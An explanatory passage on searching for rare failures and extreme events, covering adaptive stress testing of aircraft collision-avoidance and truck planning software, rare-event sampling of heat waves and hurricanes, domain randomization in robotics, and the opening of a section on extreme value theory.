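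Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, because finding just any failure is often too easy to be useful. An oncoming car, for example, can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets up the search as a game in which a learning program controls everything random in the simulator, such as gusts of wind or other people's actions, and tries to make the system under test fail. At each step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it has just chosen. It also gets a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing if it doesn't.

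Adding the logarithms of the probabilities of each step gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole run, so more likely paths to a failure score higher. Suppose one path to a collision needs three maneuvers that each have a 1 in 10 chance, and another needs one with a 1 in 1,000 chance and two with a 1 in 2 chance. The natural logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first path and −8.3 for the second. The first path scores higher because it is four times as likely. With a large enough bonus for failing, the program first learns to cause failures and then looks for more likely ways to cause them.

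Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They worked on validating the system while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. In 2018 the aviation standards body RTCA accepted it as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. The team received ACAS X as compiled software and could not see its internal state, so their search controlled only the seeds that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

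The program used tree search, a technique also used in software that plays Go. It tried a seed, completed the encounter at random and recorded the score. On later attempts it returned more often to the openings that had scored well, with a bonus for those it had seldom tried.

The team took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of American radar data and gave the program 2,000 attempts at each. The program found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, from 18 of the 100 starting positions. With three aircraft, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

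The 18% is the share of encounters in which a search of this length found some way for the pilots to end up in a collision, not the rate at which collisions happen. In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed it. In plain simulation of nearly six million encounters, the collision rate was about 1 in 5,700 for a later prototype, compared with about 1 in 4,600 for TCAS.

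Most of the failures required unusual maneuvers by pilots. In some, a pilot steered against the system's instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived toward another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these sudden moves to be even rarer than their simulator implied, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. The program finds the failures that are most likely under the simulator's model of pilots, and these may not be the most likely failures in real flight.

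Another kind of three-aircraft failure arose from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, each of three aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two. The search program found encounters in which the system then instructed all three to follow the same climb rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The simulator's probability model rated one such encounter several billion times as likely as another three-aircraft case, in which one plane ran out of room between two others. The developers already knew of the flaw and were working on it, but the finding still speaks well of the method because nobody had directed the search toward it. The program could find the flaw because the simulator contained the real collision-avoidance software and more than two aircraft.

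Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the program for making only one of them fail. Across 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, starting from 10 of the positions. When they swapped the roles, it found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed, starting from 22 positions. This agrees with the plain simulations, in which ACAS X is safer. The search also gives the developers a list of situations in which the new system does worse than the old one, which an overall failure rate does not provide. For example, ACAS X tends to issue its alerts later, which spares pilots unnecessary warnings but can reduce safety when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

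Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that the search can get stuck on a less likely one. The bound also doesn't limit the total probability of failure. If the most likely path to a collision has a probability of one in a billion, a million other paths that are each slightly less likely would add up to nearly one in a thousand.

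Such a search can still help to estimate a probability. In the sensor example, the most likely failure is an error of 5, and the efficient sampler was centered there. A tester could take the failure that adaptive stress testing finds, sample around it and weight the results. The estimate would cover that route to failure but omit any that the search missed.

### Bad drivers on a test track

Liu and Feng's group at the University of Michigan applied this kind of search to real cars in 2023. They put a driverless car on a test track and fed its software virtual traffic, so the car had to react to vehicles that weren't there and could crash into them without damage. An AI system trained on traffic data with the uneventful stretches removed drove the virtual cars, and it made them run red lights and perform other dangerous maneuvers much more often than people do.

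According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, the simulated drivers reduced the miles needed for testing by 99.99%. One test mile would then equal 10,000 ordinary miles, although the announcement's headline gives a factor of 1,000. An accident rate estimated from this traffic still depends on weights from a model of human drivers, with the risk of small errors that Liu and Feng had described the year before.

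### A commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving programs, whose vehicles crash often enough to make failures easy to find. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports the first trial on a commercial system, the planning software of the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics. Torc supported the work, and three of its staff co-wrote the paper.

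In the simulated scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane on a highway. Only the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position varied. Warner and colleagues drew a new error at every moment from a bell curve that widens with distance. At 50 meters, its standard deviation along the road was 2 meters. In plain random runs, a textbook driving model crashed 40.1% of the time, while Torc's planner did not crash in any of 2,000 runs.

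They then tried two methods that learn where to search for failures. For adaptive stress testing, they used a neural network instead of tree search. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce samples by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The program first ran 500 random sequences of position errors. It kept the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, retrained the diffusion model on those and used it to produce 500 more for another round. Warner and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 runs and tested it on 300 more.

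| | Plain simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-probability of the errors in a collision | none found | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The collisions found by adaptive stress testing were less useful than its apparent clear win suggests. Nearly all were variations on a single pattern, a problem known as mode collapse, so engineers could learn little from the several hundredth collision that they hadn't learned from the first. On average, the position errors behind them were also less likely than those from diffusion-based sampling by a factor of about 10^600 (a difference of 2.3 in log-probability is a factor of ten), though runs of different lengths make this comparison rough. The network also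 first shifted the other vehicle to the right, which served no purpose because a collision required errors that shifted it to the left.

The diffusion model produced nine collisions and ten near misses. The collisions were more varied, and the errors that caused them were about as likely as those in an ordinary random run. In four of the collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, so no planner could have prevented the crash by braking. The other five were planner failures, and they are probably the study's most useful result. Warner and colleagues give no such breakdown for the hundreds of collisions from adaptive stress testing, so it isn't clear how many of those a better planner could have avoided.

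To help engineers repair the planner, researchers reduced the collisions found by adaptive stress testing to a few typical sequences of errors. Replaying these sequences caused a collision in every scenario the researchers tried. The analysis also indicated that errors in the direction of the road matter more than sideways errors, and that the moments just before the collision matter most.

Despite the study's title, Warner and colleagues don't calculate the planner's collision rate, because they don't weight the collisions. The best evidence on the rate is still the plain simulation, which had no collisions in 2,000 runs. That puts the rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence, for this maneuver and this amount of error.

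Warner and colleagues assumed the amount of sensor error rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They treat their bell curve as the worst that a safety specification would allow, and argue that any sensor within it should be at least as safe. That seems right for the size of the errors but not for their timing. In the simulation, the error at each moment is independent of the one before, so a long run of errors to the left is very improbable. But a real sensor that has been knocked out of alignment keeps erring in the same direction. Some collisions that look nearly impossible in the simulation may therefore be more realistic than their calculated probabilities suggest.

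The search also covered very little of what can go wrong on a highway. It did not vary the weather, the state of the brakes or the number of vehicles cutting in, and the truck always detected the other vehicle, though it could misjudge its position. Warner and colleagues say they have not explored the sim-to-real gap.

Weighting alone would not turn every such search into an estimate of real risk. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) steer a diffusion model that generates a situation and the system's response together, because many failures need both a rare situation and a rare course of events within it. If each has a probability of one in a thousand, a program that draws first one and then the other finds a failure once in a million tries. They prove that their steering is a form of importance sampling, but the natural frequencies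 in their formula are those of the diffusion model, which they stress does not have to represent the real system faithfully. The method can still be used to find failures, because a proper simulator can check the candidates. But a probability calculated from the weighted results would describe only what the diffusion model tends to generate.

### Heat waves that a climate model has not yet produced

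Climate scientists search their simulators for extremes in much the same way, but they study the weather model itself and look for heat waves or hurricanes instead of failures.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, looked for week-long heat waves over France and the American Midwest in PlaSim, a fairly simple physical climate model. They started 400 simulations on July 2, each with slightly different weather, and aimed for extreme heat at the beginning of August. After an initial period that let the simulations drift apart, the program duplicated the promising ones and ended the unpromising ones every five days. It changed each copy very slightly, and because weather is chaotic, the copies soon diverged.

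The program favors hot summers, so it weights each simulation to keep the probabilities of the final heat waves correct. If it makes four copies of a simulation, each copy counts as a quarter of one. If it gives a simulation a one-in-four chance of continuing and the simulation survives, it counts as four.

The estimates depend on how the program judges which simulations are promising. Earlier programs used the current temperature, which is a poor predictor of a heat wave several weeks away. When Lancelin and colleagues used this rule, the estimates leveled off for events rarer than about once a century, wrongly suggesting that the climate had an upper limit on heat at that level. The program had missed the weather patterns that lead to the worst heat waves. This is the same problem as with the two-sided sensor, except that here the error would have looked like a finding about the climate.

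They replaced the rule with forecasts from a neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output. The network made 100 quick forecasts for each simulation, and the program favored the simulations whose forecasts were hottest on average. PlaSim runs fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers, so they could compare the results with the true frequencies. With 400 simulations, the new method gave accurate estimates for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while plain sampling of the same size was accurate only up to about once in 50 years.

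When Lancelin and colleagues used the neural network alone to simulate 50,000 summers, it got the frequencies wrong even for events that happen every decade or so. Such networks often do poorly on extremes beyond their training data, which researchers also test by withholding strong cyclones from training. The combined method uses the network only to choose which simulations to copy, and the physical model computes the weather. A poor forecast therefore wastes computing time but doesn't put impossible weather into the results. However, if the network can't predict some kinds of heat wave, it could still direct the search away from those heat waves.

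The method produced examples of a once-in-10,000-years heat wave more than 100 times as efficiently as plain simulation in both regions. The gain in estimating how often such a heat wave occurs was also above 100 in the Midwest, but in France it peaked at about 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues suspect sampling error, and think the network may forecast less well over France. Another possible reason is that many of the final heat waves descend from the same few simulations, so they carry less information about frequency than the same number of independent heat waves would, even if they are good training data.

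All these comparisons are with PlaSim, in an unchanging climate. Lancelin and colleagues say they do not address how well PlaSim's rare events match those of the real world. If PlaSim's soils dry out too slowly, the method will still quickly and accurately estimate how often the events occur in PlaSim, but that frequency will be wrong for the real world.

Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, use a neural network to compute the weather as well. They estimate how often a tropical disturbance becomes a hurricane-strength storm, starting from the actual weather on 98 occasions between August and October 2022. Their method is close to multilevel splitting. Each stage is a central pressure, from 1,000 hectopascals down to 975, and the program launches new simulations from each stage until 2,000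 of them have reached the next. If every stage has a 37% chance of leading to the next, for example, a disturbance that reaches the first stage has about a 2% chance (0.37⁴) of getting through all four steps.

The rates varied almost a thousandfold over the season and were highest for September 9, about five days before Hurricane Fiona formed. The individual steps also indicate that, in the weather that preceded Hurricane Ian, storms tended to fail in the last stages of strengthening. The method was typically 14 times as efficient as plain sampling, with a gain of 3 times when conditions favored storms and 140 times when conditions suppressed them.

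On average, the estimates closely matched those from plain sampling, with a ratio of 1.03. Both sets of estimates came from the same network, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence that they are accurate for real hurricanes. The network holds the sea temperature fixed during each simulation and its grid is too coarse for the strongest storms, and any resulting errors affect both sets equally.

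### A storm made to order

Hakim and Agrawal produced their altered Hurricane Fiona, with its central pressure of 919 hectopascals, through a search that used no weights or probabilities. Their weather model combines physical equations with a neural network and is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change to any starting value would alter the result two days later. The program slightly changed the starting temperatures, winds and pressures in whichever direction would deepen a storm near where Sandy came ashore, reran the forecast and repeated this 1,000 times. Over the first 100 to 200 rounds, the storm moved from Nova Scotia to the American coast, and in later rounds it stayed there and grew stronger.

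A penalty in the program's score kept the changes to the starting weather small, and the result depends on how heavy Hakim and Agrawal made that penalty. With no penalty, the storm reached 896 hectopascals. With a penalty five times as heavy as their standard setting, it reached 940, about the same as Sandy, and with one ten times as heavy, it reached 950. So the figure of 919 depends on how much they allowed the starting weather to change, and someone else could reasonably have allowed more or less.

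This penalty serves the same role as the log-probability in adaptive stress testing, but it is a poor substitute because a small change is not necessarily a likely one. The starting weather is described by a great many numbers, which must all shift in a coordinated way to produce the storm. Random changes of the same overall size almost never do this, which explains why 1,000 of them produced nothing close.

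Some evidence suggests the storm is possible. The same procedure turned four other Atlantic hurricanes toward the coast, with pressures between 922 and 936 hectopascals. When Hakim and Agrawal ran two higher-resolution versions of the model from the altered starting weather, the storm was only slightly weaker, at 927 and 929 hectopascals. However, these versions are not an independent check because they share most of their design with the original. The model also simulates ordinary hurricanes poorly. It put the real Fiona's pressure at 976 to 990 hectopascals over those two days, when the actual figure was about 930 to 935. But the altered storm gets much of its strength from merging with a trough, a large dip in the jet stream, which a coarse grid can represent better than a hurricane's core.

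That trough offers a way to judge how likely the storm is. At an altitude of roughly 5.5 kilometers, the trough's coldest air was −22°C. The record low for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, where measurements go back to 1963, is −21°C. The storm therefore needs a trough at the edge of what observers have recorded for the time of year, and a hurricane in the right place to meet it. Hakim and Agrawal suggest that the chance of the two coinciding might lead to an estimate of the storm's probability. That estimate would leave out similar storms that form in other ways, which would also matter to a coastal town.

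## Training on randomly varied conditions (domain randomization)

Domain randomization prepares a system before anyone knows which conditions it will meet, whereas a search looks for conditions in which a finished system fails. An engineer trains the system on many random versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will be close to one of them. Roboticists developed the method for everyday unknowns such as friction, but it also suggests a simple way to prepare for emergencies, which is to widen the range of simulated conditions until it includes some that nobody has recorded.

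### One policy for many worlds

The engineer chooses which of the simulator's settings to vary, such as the grip of the road, the weight of the car and the delay before its brakes respond, and gives each a range. At the start of each episode (one full run of the simulator), the program draws a value for every setting, and these values define one version of the world. The system acts in that world and collects rewards, and the training program adjusts the system to earn more. After many episodes, the result is a single policy, a rule that turns what the system senses into what it does. The policy has to work in all of these worlds without being told which one it is in.

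*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) states the goal as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

choose the policy π that maximizes the average of J(π, m) over worlds m drawn from p

Here J(π, m) is the total reward the policy π earns in world m, and p is the distribution the engineer chose. An engineer could also train for the worst case by maximizing the lowest J(π, m) in the family of worlds.

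These goals can lead to different policies. Suppose 99 of 100 simulated roads have normal grip and one is icy. A fast driver scores 100 on each normal road and 0 on the icy one, where it crashes, for an average of 99. A careful driver scores 90 on every road. Domain randomization selects the fast driver, while worst-case training selects the careful one. The careful driver has the better average only if more than a tenth of the training roads are icy. For a system to learn to handle an emergency, the training ranges must therefore include it, and it must be frequent enough, or lower the score enough, to change which policy has the best average.

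Worst-case training cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones if the family includes even one road on which no driver could stop, because every policy then has the same worst score.

### From random textures to a Rubik's cube

Domain randomization takes its name from a robot vision study by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Simulated camera images don't look like real ones, and making them realistic is slow and difficult, so the researchers varied them instead. They hypothesized that with enough variety, the real world would be just one more variation for the network. They rendered hundreds of thousands of crude images of objects on a table, with random colors, patterns, lights and camera positions and up to ten distracting objects. A network trained on these images to locate an object was off by about 1.5 centimeters on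 average in real webcam pictures, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters in simulated ones.

Other researchers had already varied the physics of simulators in this way, but Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) took the idea much further. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, they trained a humanoid hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of the cube. Ordinary software computed the solution, so the hand only had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube.

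Setting good ranges by hand had taken OpenAI months of trial and error on an earlier task, so the team automated it. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. After enough such runs, it moves the edge outward if the average result is above an upper threshold, or inward if it is below a lower one. The worlds get more varied only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them. By the end, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the real figure is 9.8), and the cube measured between 4.9 and 6.6 centimeters.

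The best policy completed a sequence of 26 face rotations, about the most any scrambled cube requires, in two of ten trials on the real hand. It got at least halfway in six. With so few trials, the true rate of full solutions could be from about 3% to 56%. Sensors inside the cube also helped by measuring how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway in two of ten trials and never finished.

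A simpler task gives better evidence that widening the ranges helps. The hand had to turn a block to a series of up to 50 requested positions. A policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatically widened ranges averaged slightly fewer in simulation, 40.5, but 13.3 on the real hand, so choosing by simulated score would have selected the policy that did worse in reality.

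The vision network showed the same pattern. Without randomization, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality, about as bad as random guessing. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a control policy trained without randomization stayed upright about as well as the others in simulation, but such policies made the real bicycle vibrate so strongly that it fell immediately.

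Akkaya's team also disturbed the hand in ways it had not trained for. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still turn the cube and rotate its faces in each case, though the team did not measure how much worse it did.

Some of these disturbances were newer to the system than others. A glove mainly changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and the simulator had varied both friction and geometry. The team had also trained the system with disturbances generated by small neural networks with random weights, to stand in for physical effects missing from the simulator. A poke from a toy giraffe may have affected the hand in much the same way. Tied fingers are the most impressive case because they change which movements are possible.

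### What the theory requires

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) ask when a policy trained this way is guaranteed to work in the real world. They define the sim-to-real gap as the reward the best possible policy would earn in the real world minus the reward the trained policy earns there. Their central assumption is that the real world matches one of the environments the simulator can produce, although nobody knows which one.

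Part of their argument is as follows. Suppose the family has M worlds, and some policy loses at most C points in each of them compared with the best policy for that world. If training works perfectly, domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average score, so that policy's losses over all M worlds add up to at most M × C. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any single world, including the real one, is also at most M × C.

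Settings in real simulators vary continuously, so the chance that a training world matches the real one exactly is zero. The bound then depends on the share of training worlds that are close to the real one. If that share is one in 1,000, the loss could be as high as 1,000 times C, plus a small amount for the remaining mismatch. The theory provides no guarantee if the share is zero.

This guarantee is a reason to be wary of wide ranges. If an engineer doubles the width of ten independent ranges that already surrounded the real values, the share of training worlds near the real one falls by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the guarantee weakens by the same factor. But the guarantee is only an upper limit on the loss, and OpenAI's policies trained on the widest ranges did best on the real robot hand.

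Memory helps explain how that could happen. Suppose that in half of the simulated worlds, turning the steering wheel to the right makes the car go left. A policy that responds only to the car's present position will steer the wrong way in one half of the worlds. A policy with memory can turn the wheel slightly, see which way the car moves, and steer correctly from then on. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes families of systems that no memoryless linear controller can keep stable, but that a simple controller using recent history can.

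OpenAI's policy had a memory, which it seems to have used to adapt to the conditions of each trial. In 10,000 simulated trials, Akkaya and colleagues found that flipping the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer at the start of a trial than later, when a flip took around 4 seconds. When they erased the memory partway through, the times jumped and then fell again. A separate network could predict from the policy's memory, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, though at the start of a trial its predictions were no better than chance. When the team disabled a random joint during a trial, failures rose sharply and then declined as the policy adapted, but it never did as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

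Chen and colleagues' theory assumes that the system can get from any state to any other within a limited average time, so that no mistake is permanent. For emergencies, this may be the theory's most important condition. Without it, they prove, there are families of worlds in which the loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode, which is the worst possible rate. A policy identifies its world by trying actions, and some of these can't be undone, such as a test turn of the wheel that sends a car off a cliff road. Many of the events in this field, such as crashes and levee breaches, are also permanent. Domain randomization may still work for them, but the theory's guarantees do not cover them.

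### What happens outside the family

Image recognition offers an easy way to test systems on conditions left out of their training. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort damaged pictures into 16 categories. A network trained on uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, did better than people on pictures with that noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on pictures with uniform noise, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

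Adding more variety hardly helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on every type of image in the set except one kind of noise. The networks learned to handle all eight types they had trained on, but on the missing noise they were right only 11% to 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a way to predict when such training carries over. They compared 512 ways of altering training pictures with 15 kinds of damage in a standard test, measuring similarity by a network's internal responses to each. For 12 of the 15 kinds, networks trained on more similar alterations clearly tended to make fewer errors. Similarity measured this way can differ from what a person sees, which may explain why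 the two noises that look alike to people were so different for the networks.

Mintun and colleagues then built a new test from ten kinds of image damage that were unlike the old ones but about as hard for an ordinary network. All the training methods they tried did worse on the new test than on the old one, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points on the larger of their two image collections. One method, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, reduced errors from 58.1% to 49.3% on the old test but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new one, so nearly all of its benefit had come from its resemblance to the old test. A combination of two broader methods also did 7.3 points worse on the new test, but it still reduced errors there from 57.7% to 48.3%.

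That second result favors training on a broad range of conditions. In another of their experiments, errors on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it, which suggests that breadth need not raise errors much. A network may need only a few examples close to an unfamiliar condition, and a broad collection is more likely to include them.

Larger models have since transferred more broadly. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that models trained on web images have already seen blur, snow and most other damage in the old tests. They therefore designed six highly artificial distortions that are very rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Many models did poorly, but the best matched or beat the best human observers, so narrow transfer is not unavoidable in neural networks. However, the variety in those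 models' training data came mostly from billions of photographs of the world, not from ranges an engineer had picked, so the result doesn't show that randomizing a simulator would achieve the same.

### Robots outside their ranges

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unusually well between familiar conditions that take unfamiliar values and causes that were absent from training. Cha and colleagues trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 centimeters tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. They varied friction, the mass of the robot's parts, the damping in its joints and several other settings within set ranges. The policy kept the simulated robot walking in 94.1% of runs within those ranges and in 89.5% when they widened the ranges by 10%.

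The researchers then added a spring to each joint, which the training simulator did not include. When commanded to walk at 0.8 meters per second, the robot reached 0.42 without the springs, but with them it fell or made no progress. On soft, uneven simulated ground with altered feet, it fell within six seconds each time. The real robot walked on a laboratory floor, but it fell on a gym mat six centimeters thick under every policy trained by ordinary randomization.

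Cha and colleagues explain these failures with a derivation. In the equations of motion, changing the robot's mass or friction has the same effect as adding a torque, or twisting force, at each joint. That torque depends on how the robot is moving, and the simulator's formulas determine which patterns of torque are possible. Domain randomization can prepare the robot for a difference between the simulator and the real robot only if some choice of settings produces the matching pattern. For example, no choice of mass, friction or damping makes a joint pull back toward its starting position as a spring does.

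Their remedy is to add the torques directly. At the start of each episode, the program gives a small neural network random weights, and the network then turns the robot's state into extra torques at every moment. It produces a much wider range of patterns than the simulator's own settings can, though it isn't trained to imitate anything real. Policies trained this way still walked at 0.36 meters per second with the springs, less than half their normal speed, and all of them crossed the real mat.

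The comparison is small, with three versions of each policy in the main simulated tests, and it comes from the developers of the new method. But it supports the guess that OpenAI's random networks helped the hand withstand pokes and tied fingers. Designers can prepare a system for problems they haven't thought of, as long as those problems affect the system through a channel they disturbed in training. Random torques, for example, would not help a robot whose camera had failed.

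Some habits also help under many conditions, whatever has gone wrong. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes language models that learned to use software tools under random disturbances. They became somewhat more robust to runtime errors not seen in training, apparently because they had learned to keep trying. Across one set of temporary errors, failures dropped from 808 to 702. The reported percentages imply that failures from omitting a necessary call fell from about 380 to 240, while failures from wrong calls rose from about 428 to 462. Persistence helps with a brief fault but could make other emergencies worse.

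### The price of wide ranges

Widening the range of training conditions can make a policy too cautious. In the earlier example, a car closing on another at 8 meters per second needed 5.3 meters to brake on a dry road. On ice, where it slows by only 1 meter per second every second, it needs 32 meters. If the training includes both surfaces, a policy that cannot tell them apart and must never crash has to leave 32 meters on a dry road too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of this caution and the loss of precision that comes with it. It recommends measuring the real system as well as possible before randomizing what remains uncertain. It also warns that unrealistic combinations of settings can teach a system to ignore differences that matter.

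Even small variations can lower a policy's score in training while raising its score in varied tests. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pendulum while its mass and two other properties varied by up to 10%. The policy trained with these variations scored 398 points during training, compared with 428 for one trained with fixed settings, but on 1,000 varied test runs it scored 643 compared with 440.

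Wide ranges also make learning harder. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at different widths, and training took longer with wider ranges. They suspect that with a hard enough task, a policy would succeed so rarely at first that it would never learn. Widening the ranges gradually avoids much of this problem. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead combines the learned policy with a conventional controller based on a model of the machine, so that the policy has less to learn.

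Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested training ranges of different widths with three learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks. In the narrowest range, the mass of the simulated bodies varied by up to 15% in either direction, and in the widest it varied from half to 1.8 times the normal value. One set of tests used masses 15% to 30% away from normal, with similar shifts in the other settings. The two widest ranges included these conditions, but training on them did not consistently give better results than training on the narrower ones. On a task of spinning an object with a mechanical finger, training on the narrowest range worked well even though every test condition was outside it.

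*AffordSim* (2026) offers weak evidence in the other direction from a real robot arm, which had to pick up a banana placed anywhere within a 10-centimeter window. The best model succeeded in three of ten trials after training on that window and in five of ten after training on one twice as wide. That difference could easily be chance, and training on the wider window also used four times as many demonstrations. A model can therefore fail even when its training covered the real conditions, or succeed when its training missed them slightly, so engineers still have to find a good width by testing.

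### New values, combinations and mechanisms

Domain randomization is best suited to new values of known quantities. If an engineer knows which quantity might go outside its observed range and the simulator computes the consequences correctly, training can include values far beyond that range. The humanoid's results suggest that a policy can also cope with values slightly outside the ranges it was trained on, though this can't be relied on.

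Domain randomization can also produce combinations of conditions that have never occurred together, because the program usually draws each setting independently. The most dangerous combinations remain rare, however. If a crisis requires five settings to be in the top 5% of their ranges at once, it will appear in about one training world in 3.2 million and barely affect the average reward. An engineer who suspects that a combination is dangerous can have the program draw it more often. The simulator must also model how the conditions interact, such as how floodwater collects at the curb where a car would stop during a blackout.

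Domain randomization can prepare a system for a new mechanism only if that mechanism affects the system in a way that resembles some disturbance from training. During a blackout in San Francisco, for example, Waymo's cars faced a backlog of requests to human helpers. An engineer who had never thought of a backlog could still have varied the helpers' reply time in simulation, from a second to half an hour. Each car would then have learned what to do when no answer comes. It might also have learned to resend its request, since this carries no penalty in a simulator where the delay does not depend on what the cars do. In the real city, thousands of repeated requests would have made the backlog longer.

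## Extrapolating past the record with extreme value theory

An engineer who simulates a flood larger than any on record has to decide how high the water should go. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values above a high threshold, can be used to estimate this height from the largest recorded floods. Hydrologists use the theory to plan flood defenses, and AI researchers have begun to use it to forecast how badly a language model might behave once far more people use it than tested it.

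### Two limit results

The theory is based on two results that resemble the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, averages of many independent measurements tend toward a bell curve for almost any kind of measurement.

The first result is about block maxima, such as the highest level a river reaches each year. If the maxima of longer and longer blocks settle into any stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern must belong to a single family of curves, the generalized extreme value distribution:

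P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ its shape.

The second result is about exceedances, the amounts by which events pass a threshold. For the same wide class of processes, the exceedances approach the generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

P(exceedance > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same in both formulas, but the scale σ generally differs. Gu and colleagues note that the threshold method uses data more efficiently. It can keep three large floods from a bad year and none from a dry one, whereas the block method keeps exactly one per year.

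The shape determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If it is negative, no event can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. If it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), which has no upper limit, and every extra meter of water reduces the frequency by the same factor. If it is positive, each extra meter reduces the frequency by a smaller factor than the one before, so enormous events remain possible. Statisticians call this a heavy tail.

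### One river, three shapes

Suppose a river rises more than 100 centimeters above its normal level twice a year on average, and the scale is 20 centimeters. In 1,000 years it will do so about 2,000 times, so the 1,000-year level is the one that a single exceedance in 2,000 passes:

level = 100 + (20/ξ) × (2,000^ξ − 1)

For a shape of zero, this becomes 100 + 20 × ln(2,000).

| Shape | Level passed once a year | 1,000-year level | How often the river passes 200 cm |
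|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 113 cm | 178 cm | never (200 cm is the ceiling) |
| 0 | 114 cm | 252 cm | every 74 years |
| 0.2 | 115 cm | 457 cm | every 16 years |

These rivers look the same in an ordinary year, but a two-meter wall would protect the town from the first forever and fail several times in a lifetime against the third.

A short record is not enough to show which case applies. In 25 years, the gauge would record about 50 exceedances. With the usual fitting method, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances. If the true shape is zero, the standard error is about 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, which includes the shape values in all three rows of the table. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 400 exceedances, or about 200 years of records. The hydrologist could lower the threshold to collect events faster, but the extreme value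 formula is a good approximation only above a high threshold, and small floods may follow a different curve.

### What the theory assumes

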